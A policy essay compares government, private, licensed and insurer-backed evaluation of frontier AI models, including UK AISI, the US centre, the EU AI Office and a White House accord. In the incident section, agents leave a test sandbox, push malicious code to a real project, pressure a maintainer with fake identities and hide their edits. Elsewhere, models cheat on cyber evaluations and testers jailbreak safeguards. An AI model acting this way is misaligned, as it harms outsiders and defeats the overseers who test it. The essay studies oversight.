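For some AI failures, reputation could work fairly well. If an evaluator says that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to bypass, thousands of users will test that claim as soon as the model is released, and a bad mistake may be obvious within days. But if the evaluator misses a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the mistake could stay hidden for years, either because nobody dangerous tries to use the ability or because investigators never learn that an attacker used the model.

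If disasters are rare, a long record without one is weak evidence that an evaluator is careful. Suppose the models approved by a careful evaluator carry a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, and those approved by a careless one carry a 1% chance. Over ten years, the careful evaluator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought an evaluator equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 52% confident that it is careful after ten clean years.

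Repeat checks can reveal inspectors' mistakes before a disaster does. In Gujarat, the colleges typically visited a factory within ten days of the auditor, before conditions there had changed much. AI developers would have to keep the exact version of each model that the evaluator tested, so that a second team could retest it, perhaps months later with better methods. Publishing how often each evaluator missed something would base its reputation on evidence.

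## How well do government AI evaluators work?

AI developers don't pay government evaluators, so these evaluators have no customer to lose when they report bad news. That removes the main reason auditors in Gujarat made up their numbers. But government evaluators still need skilled staff and access to the models, and ministers may have their own reasons to prefer one result over another. The UK, the United States and the European Union have each set up an office for this work, and the three offices differ greatly in their powers and resources.

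### Three offices compared

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of the UK's public supercomputers. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release. It can warn developers and ministers about a dangerous model, but it cannot block its release.

UK AISI's American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

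The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. It is the only one of the three with a legal right to make a developer open a model for testing.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
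|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Government department, with no special legal powers | Commerce Department, through voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small team with an acting director | More than 140, including over 40 on AI safety |
| Right of access to models | None | None | Yes, by formal decision |
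| Models tested | More than 30 by December 2025 | Leading American and Chinese models | None announced by early December 2026 |
| Publishes | Results, methods and free software | Guidance, but no longer its reports on models | Rules and official statements |
| After a bad result | Developer decides what to do | Developer decides, unless another part of the government steps in | Commission can order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |

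None of the three combines strong legal powers with a large team of experienced testers.

### What public testing has added

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that testers found ways round the safeguards of every model they had examined by the end of 2025. But the safeguards were improving, and the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique for defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, according to Computer Weekly.

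A government laboratory that works with several developers can compare their models on tests like these with the safeguards switched off. A developer can run the tests on its own models, but it can't easily run them on its rivals', and few people would trust the comparison if it did. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the models could finish it much faster.

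In July 2026, UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can strip its safeguards, so the gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model.

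The institute has also found problems with evaluation methods. Models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not always mean that a model has the skill being tested. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task, and the institute showed that raising this limit changes the agent's measured ability.

### A government test that reached real people

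UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an accident that led to one of the institute's most revealing findings. In July 2026, staff were comparing a new simulated network with an older one. They gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, they gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

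On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving one of the testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that an agent had gone outside the simulation and proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and found 19 actions that went beyond the task.

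| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent looked up the software project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

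The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. In several cases, though, harm was avoided only because someone was alert.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. UK AISI's report added evidence of a model trying to manipulate real people, behavior the institute had never seen before. The report also covered tests of two rivals' models under the same conditions.

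The results don't show how often Mythos 5 would behave like this in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to solve the challenge. Errors in some of the instructions also led agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the task. The institute was unsure whether the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

The institute was partly to blame. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable. In April, an agent in one of its closed test environments had already worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite precautions. After the July incident, UK AISI suspended tests of Mythos and reported itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office,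 according to Eastern Eye.

It also planned an independent review by METR and was still agreeing its scope when it published its report. A public laboratory that chooses its own reviewer has a milder version of the conflict of interest that affects private inspectors. A standing arrangement for outside reviews, with terms set before anything goes wrong, would be better.

The institute soon had simulations to test for the same kind of attack. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had published its own report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 25 days earlier, and had since added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The institute's finding illustrates why that warning was needed. It is also some evidence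 that UK AISI will publish unwelcome results about a company whose cooperation it depends on.

### Recruitment, access and secrecy

Governments compete with AI companies for the same small group of experts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, attracted by pay that universities can't match. Public laboratories probably face a similar problem, but UK AISI has at least partly overcome it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

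Government evaluators who come from AI companies know how developers work, which makes them better testers. But they may want to go back, so they could be reluctant to antagonize those companies. A waiting period like the one *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for private auditors would help, but it would make recruitment harder.

Access to models remains a weakness for both the British and the American offices. UK AISI, for example, waited 17 days for new American models. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the parties renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so the terms of testing can change with the government's priorities.

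Even UK AISI, which publishes far more than CAISI, doesn't publish everything. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but the titles and summaries of its blog posts up to then name only five. Some of the other results probably appeared in developers' own reports, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models. Some details need to stay secret, but a reader who sees only combined results cannot tell which developers' models did badly.

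Government offices also rely on outsiders for some of their work. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating agents. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and UK AISI has run cyber tests with the company Irregular. Outsourcing makes sense when testers are scarce, but it brings back the problem of incomplete contracts, so a public office still needs its own experts.

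### Promoting an industry while testing it

The US office opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then renamed it CAISSI in 2026 because it prefers to call AI "Super Intelligence". The office's stated purpose now includes helping the industry. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

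A presentation by NIST (2026) puts support for AI adoption throughout the US economy first among the office's focus areas. The office can still run careful tests, but it has an interest in not publishing a report that an American model is dangerous, because such a report could discourage customers and give foreign regulators a reason to act.

The European offices have milder versions of this conflict. UK AISI belongs to a department that also promotes the technology industry. The EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, works on innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Governments could reduce the conflict by giving testing and promotion to different departments, or at least by guaranteeing the testers' right to publish.

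### Political control in the United States

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

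In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. It had hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

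NIST still publishes under the CAISSI name. It has since issued guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and has asked for comments by February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But guidance on how to test models doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

The centre's model assessments from earlier in 2026 include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies. Publishing faults in foreign models but not in American ones would mislead buyers even if every published test was accurate. There is no evidence that this was the policy, but outsiders can't rule it out without published reports on American models.

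Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. This would be an unusual kind of capture, because the pressure would come through the evaluator's own government. Their warning is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding so far.

Some people think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because a $10 million office can't test many models thoroughly, and its findings matter only if somebody with power acts on them. UK AISI seems to have benefited from similar connections. Jade Leung works for the institute and advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute cites the prime minister's office as one of its backers. The institute doesn't have a permanent director either. Adam Beaumont, who was already in charge in December 2025, is still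 interim director.

UK AISI has kept publishing results about named models, so outsiders can check whether its political connections have made it timid. CAISI has moved closer to the White House while publishing less, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is gaining influence there or becoming more obedient.

American officials seem to have judged Anthropic more by how far it had cooperated than by any test of its models. According to *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), Lutnick told the news website Axios on 1 September that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had given it in March after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

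### Was the June 2026 order a licensing system?

Hatheway recounts that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a group of officials and industry executives to work out how the government could examine new models before release. One option gave the job to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

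On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice.

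A developer that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has almost as much reason to get approval before selling its own as it would under a licensing system, even though the June order doesn't require it. A three-week withdrawal could cost the developer far more than a 30-day wait, because customers who had started to rely on the model might leave.

An ordinary licence also has published criteria and usually a right of appeal. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so developers can't be sure what test results would lead the government to block a model, and the public can't tell whether it acted because of a dangerous result or a political dispute.

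The episode does show that the US government can act quickly against a model it is worried about, which UK AISI cannot do. Informal pressure may also be easier to adjust than a law as models improve. But that power belonged to the Commerce Department and the White House, and they would have had it without any evaluation. Evaluators make that power safer only if officials have to explain how the test results justify their decision.

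### What the EU can demand from developers

The EU has put its powers into law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how it can increase the pressure on a developer:

1. It can demand documents and information, such as technical descriptions and reports on a model.
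2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can sometimes avoid a penalty by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

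Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators' access to a model can include its source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators were looking at.

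Under the EU rules, the Commission decides what an evaluation needs, and the developer must not impose limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation. The developer still owns the model, but the law gives the Commission some of the owner's residual control rights. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had no such rights.

The rules also require the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert who isn't independent, and the Commission can end the appointment. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

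Developers have at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission must generally keep their trade secrets confidential. If it thinks the public interest justifies publishing something a company considers secret, it must warn the company first. Even a thorough EU evaluation might therefore produce a fairly short public report.

### How far the EU has used its powers

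The Commission first sent information requests, which more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received by late August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). On 9 October, it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

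OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to developers cover subjects such as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Unlike UK AISI, the office was not limited to what the companies chose to share.

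In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the office had used the first of its powers, requesting information, and had announced no evaluation, order or fine.

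Four months is a short time for a regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, and against other platforms later, but none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations alone made platforms take the law more seriously.

A more serious obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law can be read this way. If they are right, the EU may be unable to act when a model escapes from a developer's test environment before release, even though it can inspect the same model once it is on sale.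 The July incident at UK AISI suggests that testing is already one of the more dangerous stages in developing and deploying a model.

The other obstacle is staff. The 40 or so people in the AI safety unit have to cover every leading developer, and the AI Office is also responsible for many products built on those developers' models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The Commission will probably need outside experts for any difficult evaluation, but many people with recent experience of frontier models have worked for developers or had contracts with them. If the Commission applies the 12-month test strictly, it may have few qualified experts to choose from.

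## How would private AI auditors under public rules work?

The European Commission may struggle to find outside experts because private testing of frontier models is still a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time. Yet many plans for AI oversight would leave most of the checking to private bodies and have the government set the rules. How well such a plan works depends on who licenses the auditors, who chooses and pays them, and what happens when a developer fails an audit.

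### Today's private evaluators

METR, a non-profit in California, tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research, in London, looks mainly for deception, such as a model hiding its real aims from the people using it. At the end of 2025, METR had only roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break through models' safeguards.

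The field is funded by donations and payments from developers. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers, because one that dislikes its findings can stop giving it early access.

Most evaluators can use a model only as an ordinary customer would, but a few get more access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models, Anthropic showed METR test results and descriptions of the safeguards. For another analysis, METR read the full version of a company's safety document, so it could tell the public whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. OpenAI has also privately told METR what it expected from future models, and METR used this information to assess the risks of GPT-5.1 Codex-Max.

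Developers sign a separate, usually confidential contract for each evaluation, and they have a lot of influence over its scope, its timing and what the evaluator can publish. Some developers' reports on new models don't name the outside evaluators. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators should choose their own methods and disclose any financial dependence on a developer and any limits on access or publication. These terms are sensible, but a developer can refuse them and hire another evaluator.

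### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who know where to look for problems. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

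The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The public facts don't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since somebody whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, its remaining employees may now tell METR less. An audit agreement could reduce this problem by naming the employees who may speak to the auditor, listing what they may share, and having somebody outside the company settle disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers.

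### Professional audits with levels of assurance

The paper proposes a profession of AI auditors much like the one that checks company accounts. An audit would work as follows:

1. A non-profit oversight body accredits auditors, using standards that the government has approved.
2. The developer hires a lead auditor, who can bring in specialists in subjects such as biology or computer security.
3. The auditors check the developer's safety claims and practices, using tests, internal documents and interviews with staff.
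4. The developer sees a draft and can correct factual errors. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disagreements.
5. The developer's board and senior executives receive the full report, as regulators do in some cases. The public gets a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

The audit would cover the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A developer may protect its best-known product well while its staff use a riskier model that customers never see. It may also loosen a filter a week after the test. Under the proposal, after any important change, an audit certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditors had checked again.

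The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | Cost | Expected to be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Key systems in more depth, safety records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
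| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and major decisions, as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they can catch carelessness, such as a written safety policy that nobody follows, but probably not a determined attempt to deceive them. At AAL-3, they should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume the company is trying to cheat, such as checking compliance with a treaty between the United States and China. The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones.

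A developer that fails an audit gets a list of recommended fixes, which it can often make before the results come out. The proposal itself would not stop the developer from releasing the model, so the pressure would have to come from customers, insurers or a law. The paper suggests starting with government purchasing, so that a health or defence department could buy only from developers that had passed an audit.

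The developer would choose and pay the auditor, at least at the lower levels. The paper acknowledges the danger in this and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying, such as an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams.

Accountants' independence rules include another safeguard that would be hard to copy. They often treat it as a warning sign if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord described below would exceed both limits, because even if they all paid equal fees, each would provide about 17% of the total. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. AI auditors will therefore need some clients that aren't frontier AI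 companies, or a looser rule.

A more immediate problem is the shortage of qualified auditors. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes ten people four months, and each of the six companies has two a year. Those audits would require the equivalent of 40 full-time auditors, which the field could probably supply. But if AAL-3 required a permanent team of 40 at each company, it would take 240 auditors, which might be most of the people now doing this work, including those in government. The shortage also gives developers an excuse to go without independent evaluations, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires them of signatories only if they can find a qualified evaluator.

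The paper proposes training academic researchers, letting accounting firms team up with AI specialists, and allowing people without accreditation to do limited technical work under a lead auditor. It also suggests protecting careful auditors from some lawsuits, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models. These measures should work for the lower levels, but they will take years to produce enough auditors for the higher ones. If AAL-3 audits became mandatory now, most would be done badly.

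The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could get more work if governments adopted the plan.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Professional audits leave open what counts as safe enough. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed an answer they called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. These regulators are now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

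Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules, while companies have no right to choose the public's values. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVO laws.) They divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets outcomes for risks such as biological weapons, self-harm or models that copy themselves.
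2. Organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods are independent and good enough for the risks they want to check.
3. A developer submits to checks by a licensed IVO, which designs and runs the tests itself.
4. The government can take the licence away if the IVO misled it, lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

The developer normally chooses and pays the IVO. A developer that fails the assessment doesn't get the certificate or its benefits, which could include cheaper insurance and access to government contracts. The most valuable benefit may be protection in lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would give certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so if somebody sued over harm done by a model, the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise.

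Several American legislatures have taken up the idea, according to Hadfield and Freedman and to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

| Place | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Requires the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers |
| Connecticut | Law, enacted in spring 2026 | Sets up a pilot lasting several years with up to five IVOs, whose certificates help in court but give no complete protection |
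| California, SB 813 | Failed | Would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards |
| Ohio | Introduced | Gives certified developers the presumption of reasonable care |
| Virginia | Under study by a state commission | No scheme yet |

Unlike the state schemes, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to take part. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that expected to fail could stay out and risk losing in court.

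AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so an IVO would have a financial incentive to be lenient. The pollution auditors in Gujarat and the credit-rating agencies before 2008 had the same incentive, with bad results. Competition could make this worse, because IVOs might try to attract developers by being more lenient than their rivals.

Letting developers choose their IVO is a problem even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five IVOs has an independent 80% chance of noticing. If the developer is assigned one at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five and publish only the most favorable result, the chance rises to 67%. Real IVOs would tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

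Hadfield and Freedman reply that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence. This is a real threat only if the government finds out, so it would have to employ its own experts to repeat some of the tests. It would also help to make developers register each attempt at certification before it starts, so that they could not hide a failure, and to have the government assign the IVO. The government would still set outcomes and the IVOs would still design tests under these rules, so the objection is to the way legislators have drafted these schemes rather than to IVOs in general.

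If certification gave complete protection from lawsuits, a lenient certificate would take away victims' right to compensation. The presumption in the Ohio bill is safer, because a court could still hear evidence that the developer or the IVO had been careless. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that granting broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Making insurers carry the risk

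AI Frontiers proposes replacing this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong. Developers would have to insure against the harm their models do to other people. The government would license the insurers, as it already does, and set the minimum cover. The developer would choose an insurer, and the insurer would choose the auditor and pay it out of the developer's premiums. After a bad audit, the insurer could raise the premium, insist on changes or refuse to insure the developer. If every insurer refused, the developer could not legally operate.

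A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. The insurer needs about $10 million a year to break even, before its own costs. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.2%, it needs only $2 million. This gives the insurer a reason to pay for an accurate audit and the developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

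But an AI disaster could cost far more than any insurer can pay. If the damage in this example came to $100 billion, the safeguards would be worth $800 million a year to society but would still save only $8 million in premiums, so the developer would have 1% of the incentive it should have. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and some already exclude harm done by AI from their policies.

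Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American nuclear reactors must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides how to pay. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. But $16 billion might still be too little for an AI accident, and there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost.

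A different criticism, from Hadfield and Freedman, is that insurers can't set a price until the law is clear about who is liable for what. The government would therefore have a good deal of work to do before compulsory insurance could start. Such insurance also does little about harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, since the insurer would never receive a claim.

Insurance looks most promising for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise suggests a larger role for insurance in the everyday use of AI than in the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Audits backed by insurers could be a useful part of a system that had another way of dealing with catastrophes.

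### The White House accord

The United States has started with a much simpler system. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, and later announcements use that name.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently, and has a board committee oversee everything.

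The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal team is not much use unless it can take concerns above the executives, which makes the board committee important.

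The companies agreed their first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
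| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, and companies will hire them a month before the companies have to settle the standards for their controls. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could therefore pass with weak controls, as long as they worked as it intended.

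Nobody licenses these auditors, and each company picks its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that designed its controls and another could hire an outsider, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if auditors had to be accredited, but the text of the accord confirms the criticism.

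If an audit finds a problem, the findings go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no clear penalty if the company doesn't fix the problem or never finishes an audit. Some of the wording is also noncommittal. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January.

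The administration's defenders can reply that it has other ways to punish a company. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the task force's October warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies have reason to take the warning seriously, because in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The accord also leaves room for a later law. But the administration has not published what would trigger punishment, so companies may try to please it rather than hire good auditors.

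The accord got six competing companies to promise outside audits and then to set a date for hiring the auditors. Outsiders can judge whether those audits have any value only if the companies publish who did them, what the auditors could see and what they found. The announced deadlines don't require the companies to publish this information.

### Should AI auditors need a licence?

Congress would have to decide this question if it turned the accord into law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main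 bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The argument for licensing evaluators is that a developer free to hire anyone can hire someone incompetent or friendly to it. Without a licence to revoke, the government has no easy way to stop a bad evaluator from working. Anthropic would be subject to these evaluations, so it has an interest in keeping its choice of evaluator as wide as possible.

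There are reasonable arguments against licensing. It could keep out new evaluators when there are already too few, and the first official criteria might reward paperwork over skill at finding dangerous abilities. A government could also use licences to punish evaluators whose findings embarrassed it, which is a serious worry in a country whose own testing centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular models.

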